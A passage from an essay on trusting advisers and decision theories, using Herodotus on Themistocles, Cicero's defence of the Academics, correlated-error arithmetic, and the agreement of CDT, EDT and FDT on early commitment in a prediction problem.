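Total trust is still only A's view of B, however many decisions it covers. A woman who believes in astrology may totally trust her astrologer about whom to marry, but her trust would be weak evidence that he gives good advice. The definition also assumes that everyone maximises expected utility given their probabilities. We can therefore use it to compare two forecasters, but not to settle whether Rhoda should weigh risks differently or whether a CDT agent should become an FDT agent.

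### Agreement among rivals

Asking several advisers can reduce the influence of any one adviser's bias. After the Greeks defeated the Persian fleet at Salamis in 480 BC, their commanders met to award a prize to the man who had served best in the war. According to Herodotus's *Histories* (1920 translation), each commander voted for himself first, and most put the Athenian Themistocles second. Out of jealousy, the commanders sailed home without awarding the prize, but people all over Greece praised Themistocles as the wisest of the Greeks.

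This seems a reasonable way to read the votes. Each commander had a motive to overrate himself but not Themistocles, so the second-place votes were better evidence of who had served best than the first-place votes. The same reasoning may apply to methods of forming beliefs. If a method worth trusting has to rank itself first, as Lewis argued, its second choice may be more informative than its first.

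Cicero used a similar argument to defend the Academics, sceptical philosophers who refused to commit themselves to any doctrine. He claimed that each of the other schools ranked its own wise man first and the Academic second. From this he concluded that the Academic was probably right to rank himself first.

Cicero's argument is weaker than the case for Themistocles, because the other schools may have had a different reason for their second choice. A Stoic might prefer a sceptic to an Epicurean only because the sceptic doesn't assert the opposite of what Stoics believe. Suppose three sailors disagree about whether the harbour lies to the north, east or south. Each would rather drop anchor than sail in a direction he thinks is wrong. Dropping anchor is then everyone's second choice, even though it is the only option certain not to get them to the harbour.

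Agreement among advisers is also weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose three advisers each pick the better of two procedures 65% of the time, and all three recommend B. If their mistakes are independent, someone who was 50% confident in B beforehand should become about 86% confident. If they always make the same mistakes, perhaps because they all learned from one teacher, she should be only 65% confident, since the second and third recommendations add nothing.

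CDT, EDT and FDT all recommend committing to one-boxing if the predictor hasn't yet looked at the agent. Their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement among three versions of one theory would be, but the theories aren't fully independent. All three maximise expected payoffs, so if that were a mistake, they would all share it.

Even so, the three theories' agreement that an agent should commit herself early gives her good reason to do so. Because all three imply this, it isn't a reason to prefer any one of them.

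Suppose an agent is 40% confident in CDT, 30% in EDT and 30% in FDT, and the predictor is due at 8 p.m. At 7, all three theories recommend committing to one-boxing, so she can do it without settling which of them is true. If she is still uncommitted at 9, only EDT and FDT recommend one-boxing, and her combined confidence in them is 60%.
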